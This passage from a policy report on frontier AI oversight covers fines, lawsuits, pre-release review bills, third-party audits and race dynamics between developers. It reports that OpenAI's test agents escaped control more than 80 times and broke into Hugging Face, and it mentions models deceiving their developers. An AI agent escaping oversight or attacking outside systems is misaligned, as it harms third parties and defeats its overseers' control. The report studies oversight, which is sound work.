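The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should catch more of these models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its capabilities and number of users. This seems a better design because the threshold is then a presumption that a regulator can correct, though developers are somewhat less certain of their duties.

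### What a fine means to a company earning $185 million a day

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals less than half an hour.

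A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*chance of being fined × size of the fine > gain from the violation*

Suppose Anthropic's safety framework required two weeks of testing before a release, and the company considered skipping it. Anthropic takes in about $2.6 billion in two weeks. If we assume the delay would cost it only 5% of that, because most customers would keep paying for the existing models, skipping the tests would gain it about $129 million. A $1 million fine would be less than 1% of the gain, even if the company were certain to pay it. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, but if a court treated each of the 14 days as a separate violation, the fines would still total only about a ninth of the gain.

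At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year, so an EU fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. It would outweigh the $129 million gain if the company expected even a 7% chance of paying it.

However, the AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, and Anthropic has grown fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion, which makes the maximum fine $168 million, or less than a day of revenue at the 2026 rate. Skipping the tests would then be a bad bet only if the company expected at least a 77% chance of a maximum fine. If the Commission did not decide until 2027, the fine would probably be based on the much higher revenue of 2026, so a slow case could cost the company more.

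These figures leave out most of what a company might fear from breaking the law, including bad publicity, lost government contracts and private lawsuits. Still, they suggest that the fine is probably not why a developer complies with SB 53.

### Enforcement so far relies mostly on older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a claim under it can be based on a violation of another statute. In the nuisance claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet and so interferes with rights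 that the whole community shares.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight while assuring the public that it kept strict control, and that it broke its own internal policies. Breaking those policies would also violate SB 53 if they are part of OpenAI's published safety framework. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

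The state wants binding orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That amount is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. With two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the maximum would be about $400,000 if a court counted only the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, and $5 billion if it counted a million Californians who relied on misleading statements. California courts have accepted very large counts before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

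For a developer of OpenAI's size, a court order could matter more than any of these sums. A judge could require specific controls that SB 53 leaves to the company, such as better-isolated test environments or continuous monitoring, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it ignored the order.

Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's attorney general filed the first such case by a state on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The suit names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more attorneys general sued in October over harm to minors, using a consumer-protection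 case against Meta as their template (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Axios reported later that month in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. For a first offence under its general powers, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine. A company that breaks the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

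Because these cases rely heavily on claims of deception, voluntary promises create legal risk. A developer that promises constant monitoring and fails to provide it is easier to sue than one that promised nothing. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vaguer. SB 53 only partly prevents this, since it requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them keep it vague.

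The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and it does not appear to have fined any. This is unsurprising, because the Commission took about two years to fine the social network X after opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act, another recent technology law.

### Few clear cases of changed behaviour

Privacy law provides the clearest example of a regulator changing what an AI developer did. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and lost that market for four weeks. It restored the service after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, none of which it had offered in Italy before the order.

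California's investigation of OpenAI has produced a smaller change. The California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Xinhua reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, legal pressure brought out information that publicity had not. But the office also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe the full set of incidents.

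OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, but it did so in a report on August 26, before California announced its formal investigation. Embarrassment and customer demands could explain those promises just as well as the law could.

The evidence that SB 53 itself has changed what developers do is weak. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, but it already had a detailed voluntary policy. There is no public example of SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models causing a leading developer to postpone a release or abandon a model. However, both are recent, and a developer has little reason to announce that a law forced it to delay.

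### Federal review before release

The federal government now reviews some models before release, but no statute requires it to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. The White House's framework for this testing is officially voluntary and was still unpublished in September.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but they don't explain how that approval works. The reports in September that the White House wanted to review new models before Britain's testers saw them also suggest that developers take its wishes seriously. Developers have practical reasons to do so, because the government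 is a customer and can make business difficult in other ways.

In practice, a developer is likely to show a major new model to the federal government and wait for a response. But the public cannot read the rules on which models need review, how long a review takes or which results would be unacceptable. A developer might agree to hold back a model if the government asked, but it is unclear what law the government could use against one that refused. An administration that lost interest could end the reviews without asking Congress.

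### Three bills on testing and blocking

Three bills in Congress would give federal review a legal basis. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | Who may block a release |
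|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

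Under MONITOR, a developer cannot release a model without approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay releases by default. With a power to block, a release can go ahead if nobody acts in time. Licensing is therefore the stronger safeguard, but it also burdens developers more, particularly if the regulator cannot hire enough people.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Without binding standards, officials would have less basis for blocking a model, and a developer would find it harder to predict what might get a model blocked.

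Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE AI the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment and before public release, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grew, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. According to the newsletter, this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

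The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and internal deployment comes after at least some testing. A review timed for internal deployment might therefore have come too late. However, evaluators already working inside OpenAI could have noticed the earlier warning signs that California alleges the company missed. The liability rule would apply more directly, because it would protect third parties such as Hugging Face.

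The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a floor that would let states adopt stronger protections, and none of the three would override stricter state laws. By contrast, a Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That trade might appeal to a developer that expected federal officials to use the blocking power rarely.

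### Do regulators know enough, and can they act in time?

Critics of outside regulation argue that governments understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and move too slowly to keep up. This criticism has considerable merit. California's incident reports go to an emergency-management agency that lacks long experience assessing AI. New York's law will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after passage, and a developer releasing a major model every 110 days could release five in that time.

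*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a regulator does not need to know as much as the companies do. Under laws like SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. The report presents this as a way to avoid the risks of both acting early, which could lock in bad rules, and waiting, which could leave the public exposed. The evidence that companies disclose can inform better rules later.

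This answers the objection about expertise only if the government can verify what it reads. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or run its own tests. The office receives summaries written by the company, and otherwise depends on incident reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Staffing is part of the difficulty. Three people who wrote or advised on the report have since moved, one to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

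Still, the companies' greater expertise does not guarantee that they know what their models are doing. The California Attorney General's Office says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A government inspector would not have needed to understand the models better than OpenAI's researchers to ask who was monitoring the logs.

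Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it is too early to give up on policy, even if AI may soon be able to build its own successors. The same issue reports that California has proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Emergency orders under the SAFE AI bill would be available almost immediately, well before the rest of the bill took effect.

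Governments can act faster under existing laws than by passing new ones. California sued OpenAI under existing law 118 days after the company disclosed the break-in. That is quick for a government but slightly longer than the usual interval between major models, and a judgment could take years. A court can compensate victims or change how a company tests its next model. To stop a dangerous release a week away, a government needs officials who already know about the model and have the legal power to block its release. No US statute written for frontier AI yet provides that power.

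## Independent auditors and the problem of who pays them

California's officials mostly have to rely on what developers write about themselves. An independent auditor could check those statements from inside the company, and the state would not have to hire the experts itself. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor.

### What an outside audit adds

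Outsiders have reason to doubt an internal audit, because the company employs the auditor. A third-party auditor can examine the same confidential material and publish a conclusion, which informs customers, insurers and regulators without revealing the material. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors could bring a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review.

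A full audit also covers much more than a short test of one model. Suppose outside testers spend two weeks trying to get a model to help them design a biological weapon, and fail. They have learned something about the model, but they don't know whether a thief could copy its weights and remove the safeguards, whether the company later released the version they tested, or whether managers would have delayed the release if the testers had succeeded.

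Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by a test of one component, which they call an abstraction error. They want auditors to examine a developer's digital systems, computing hardware and governance, including its use of unreleased models. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would compare the company's practices with the law, industry best practice and its own policies, so following weak internal policies would not be enough to pass.

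### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves, because two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What readers must take on trust | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, using some non-public information | Much of what the company tells the auditor, and most of what happens elsewhere in the company | Yes; the best current practice |
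| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, but the auditor cannot rule out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to rule out serious deception | Very little | No |

Suppose a company says it tested the final version of its model for hacking ability. At AAL-1, the auditor might accept this and examine the test results. At AAL-2, the auditor might also check the claim against internal records and interview the staff who ran the test. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be confident that the company had not falsified those records or hidden a more capable model.

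Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. When they wrote in January 2026, even the best outside assessments had reached only the lowest level. The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November give outsiders more access than most earlier arrangements. But Transluce's six-week pilot covers a few models rather than the company's security and decision-making, so it probably still falls short of AAL-2.

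### Why the client's money matters

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. An auditor who reports a serious failure may therefore lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones.

Suppose an AI auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $2 million on average. If being caught lying would cost the auditor $8 million, a false report is profitable if the chance of being caught is below 25%. Many auditors would tell the truth anyway, but the developer chooses its auditor and needs to find only one who would not.

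This problem is probably worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. A large accounting firm can afford to lose one client among thousands, whereas a specialist AI auditor might have only three or four.

Auditors can also be biased without lying. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

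The usual reply is that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any single client. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on AI auditing bills, argues that auditors have a great deal to lose. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it approved Enron's books. The same example shows that the risk to an auditor's reputation doesn't always prevent a bad audit.

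### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send its pollution regulator an annual audit, done by an auditor the factory hires and pays. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

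The prices suggested that many audits were not real. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were apparently reporting some readings they had never taken.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants to move to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The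 least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

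In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including disconnecting a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the repeat checks. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The experiment is also a single study of small and medium-sized factories in one Indian state. Still, it is unusually good evidence, because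 the researchers measured the pollution as well as examining the paperwork.

### What could carry over to AI

A regulator could copy random assignment and central payment fairly directly by keeping a list of approved auditors, charging every large developer a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Developers could then no longer reward auditors for leniency. They would probably object to showing their most valuable secrets to people they had not chosen. Background checks and on-site review could address part of that objection.

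However, assigning auditors at random works best when there are many of them. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, each would expect to audit the same companies repeatedly and might hope to sell them other services.

An overseer of AI auditors would also have to repeat a larger share of their work. Suppose an audit team in Gujarat filed false reports on 15 plants, the most it could audit in a year, and inspectors independently rechecked each plant with a probability of 20%. The chance that they would recheck at least one of the 15 is

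1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

If an overseer rechecks 20% of audits at random, an AI auditor with three clients has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of having at least one audit rechecked. To raise that chance to 96%, the overseer would have to recheck about two-thirds of all audits.

AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution audits because AI has no agreed measure of danger. In Gujarat, auditors and inspectors measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, so a large and repeated gap between their readings pointed to a bad auditor. AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still "notoriously difficult" to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. If one auditor finds that a model cannot help an amateur make a weapon and another finds that it can, the first may have been dishonest or may just have used weaker prompts. Paying AI auditors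 for matching one another's results could also encourage them all to use the same flawed test.

Much of an AI audit is about simpler facts, though. A second auditor could check whether the company released the version it had tested, kept the logs it promised and reported the incidents it knew about. Rechecks, and any pay for accuracy, could sensibly start with questions like these.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce with AI developers. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected a powerful regulator to act on honest reports. An honest audit might have much less effect if nobody who reads it can impose a serious penalty or stop a release.

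### The audit laws of 2026

Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but only Illinois requires a developer to have an audit.

| Law | What it does | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year | Signed July 6, 2026; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Requires a state agency to set criteria for approving expert auditors | Signed September 9, 2026; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
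| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones | Signed September 9, 2026; ban starts January 1, 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to recommend a law on licensing auditors | Enacted in 2026; legislators could consider a bill in early 2027 |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines large frontier developers much as California does, by computing power and annual revenue. A company that first meets this definition after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

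The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and must describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. This could help outsiders learn who inside a developer has the power to stop a release. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and the audit provisions do not require new tests of its models.

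Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact the version it shows them on the same grounds. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to get some, but the audit provisions do not specify how.

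Illinois addresses part of the conflict of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can stay, though even Gujarat's failed system had such a limit. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

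California's laws regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, auditors the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept payment from the companies they assess at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. They must report each year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence. But the law gives them no right to enter a company and does not require the audits themselves to be published.

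Under an earlier version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. The presumption would have made a good audit result much more valuable to developers, increasing demand for audits but also for lenient auditors.

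AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state can investigate them, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version's digest describes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and developers, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it.

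Illinois's first mandatory audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry becomes compulsory. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the profession has not yet agreed on standards for frontier AI. The first auditors, paid by the developers they audit, will therefore have to work out much of the standard themselves.

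OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). More requirements are likely. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

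### Could audits make unsafe companies look safe?

Critics worry about safety-washing, in which a company uses an audit to appear safer than it is. This can happen even when the auditor is honest. If a developer in Illinois publishes a framework that commits it to very little, the auditor could accurately report that the developer complied, and the developer could then truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit. Few customers would read far enough to learn what the auditor had checked.

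Brundage and colleagues suggest standard reports that state each audit's scope and assurance level, so that a company could not easily present an AAL-1 audit as something stronger. They also suggest letting auditors choose their own criteria instead of only confirming those the company selected.

Their answer to dishonest auditors is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But the Act left companies paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but the law did not include this.

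Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to disqualify auditors achieves little by itself. The regulator already had that power, yet it distrusted the audits so much that its review of them was mostly a formality. An overseer of AI auditors would probably need to repeat some of their work, as the inspectors in the experiment did, and would need a budget that developers could not cut. SB 813 requires California to write procedures for suspending its approved auditors but does not require the state to recheck their findings. Until somebody rechecks them, safety-washing seems a serious risk, and customers should treat a clean audit as fairly weak evidence.

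### Are there enough auditors?

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI involved six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. If a full audit took five times as much work, auditing ten developers once a year would require about 100 full-time auditors. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that annual audits of the leading companies would not require an enormous new profession.

Outside audit firms, like internal audit teams, are short of people who know both AI and auditing, and AI developers can offer many of these people better-paid jobs. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, because the people who know AI systems best have often worked for the companies that build them.

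Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work so that no single firm needs every skill. Illinois similarly lets an auditor meet the competence requirement through experience of contracting technical experts. California exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence rules, which may bring large accounting firms into the market. These firms have established methods and many staff, but most of their staff know little about how a model could deceive its developer.

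Rapid growth in auditing could also lower the quality of audits. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its warning is reasonable because an official registry could make a weak auditor look qualified.

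Regulators could watch audit fees for an early sign of trouble. In Gujarat, the average fee was well below the cost of doing the work. An audit of a frontier developer should raise the same suspicion if its fee would pay for only a few days of expert time. Illinois requires the auditor to disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest, but does not specifically require it to disclose its fee or hours.

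### Findings that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer may replace its main model well before the next annual audit, or change the filters around an existing model without releasing anything.

They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds. For example, an auditor might report that a particular filter on a particular version of a model blocked nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. If the company replaced the filter, the finding would lapse automatically, and the company could no longer cite it.

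An outside auditor, like an internal one, could review governance periodically and also after a major release or a serious incident, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in. Automated monitoring could track what changes fastest, such as a model's responses to outside users and its safeguard settings.

Continuous monitoring would answer much of the objection, but the auditor would need a lasting connection to the company's systems, which gives thieves another way in. Automated checks can also miss a danger that nobody programmed them to look for. A developer that controls the contract could end the monitoring if it produced unwelcome results, so who chooses and pays the auditor would matter even more than it does for an annual audit.

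## Does competition wear down internal safeguards?

An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to judge it leniently. The developer's own safety staff depend on it even more, and its rivals may release a better model next month.

The argument that competition wears down internal safeguards rests on four claims: safety work takes time, rivals gain while a developer delays, the people who run internal assurance answer to executives who are hurt by the delay, and much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the company, who have no say in its decisions. If all this is true, a developer will take less care than would be best for everyone, even if its managers are honest and understand the risks.

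### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models much of this argument mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, then chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

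A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

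*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With *µ* set to 1, the chance of a disaster is:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

More teams and greater enmity increase the danger. A larger *µ* reduces it, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

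Knowledge can also increase the danger. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 each learn their own capability, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. The chance is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. AI developers know a lot about one another's capabilities from public benchmarks. These results are not an argument against publishing safety audits, because audits would reveal a rival's precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues did not model uncertainty about those.

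The percentages are not estimates for real AI companies. The model has a single finish line, whereas several AI developers sell systems at the same time and release new ones every few months. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, any of which might punish a careless team. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes each team suffers fully from a disaster it causes, while much of the harm a real developer causes can fall on others.

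### A game between two developers

A simpler game shows what a penalty would have to do. Two developers each decide whether to test a new model carefully or cut corners. The numbers are invented and stand for each developer's profit after any losses from its own accidents.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 (rival gets 10) | 4 (rival gets 14) |
| Developer cuts corners | 14 (rival gets 4) | 6 (rival gets 6) |

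A developer that cuts corners earns 14 instead of 10 if its rival is careful, and 6 instead of 4 if its rival cuts corners too. Each developer therefore does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 6, although both would have earned 10 if both had been careful.

An expected penalty of more than 4 makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If a regulator catches only 20% of the developers that cut corners, the fine has to be above 20, which is more than a developer could earn by cutting corners. A weaker penalty might restrain only one of the two developers. With an expected penalty of 3, a developer facing a careless rival does better by being careful (4 against 3), but a developer facing a careful rival still gains by cutting corners (11 against 10).

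A strict enough rule would leave both developers with 10, and neither would ever pay the fine. A developer that cuts corners when there is no rule can therefore still be sincere in asking for one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the loudest advocate of slowing the pace of frontier development, according to Duball. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he and the head of Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after the White House meeting in September that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". But Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it loses little when one of them falls behind another.

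Internal assurance helps when a company misunderstands its own interests. Suppose managers expect to earn 14 by cutting corners but have overlooked a flaw that would cost the company 5 in lost customers. An auditor who finds the flaw shows them that they would earn only 9, which makes careful testing the better choice. If the loss of 5 fell on strangers instead, the managers would still earn 14 by cutting corners, even if they believed the auditor.

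Developers also meet more than once, which could help keep them careful. Suppose each is careful until the other cuts corners, then cuts corners forever. If the chance of another round is always *q*, staying careful is worth 10/(1 − *q*) on average, and cutting corners first is worth 14 + 6*q*/(1 − *q*). Staying careful is at least as good when *q* is 1/2 or more.

The threat of retaliation can deter developers from cutting corners only if each can tell whether the other has done so, and rivals cannot see the results of confidential internal audits. The threat also fails if a developer expects its next model to give it a decisive lead, because later retaliation would no longer matter.

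### How safety frameworks deal with rivals

If the argument is right, we would expect developers to relax their published safety frameworks as they fear their rivals more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this.

| Framework | What the company may do if rivals go ahead without comparable safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency" |
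| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue without the strongest safeguards, which it promises only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have them too |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No provision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements, under four conditions |

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It could loosen this commitment in an emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" being about to cause a global catastrophe. By 2024, another developer's lack of equivalent safeguards could be reason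 enough to loosen it, though Anthropic said it would then also urge the US government to regulate.

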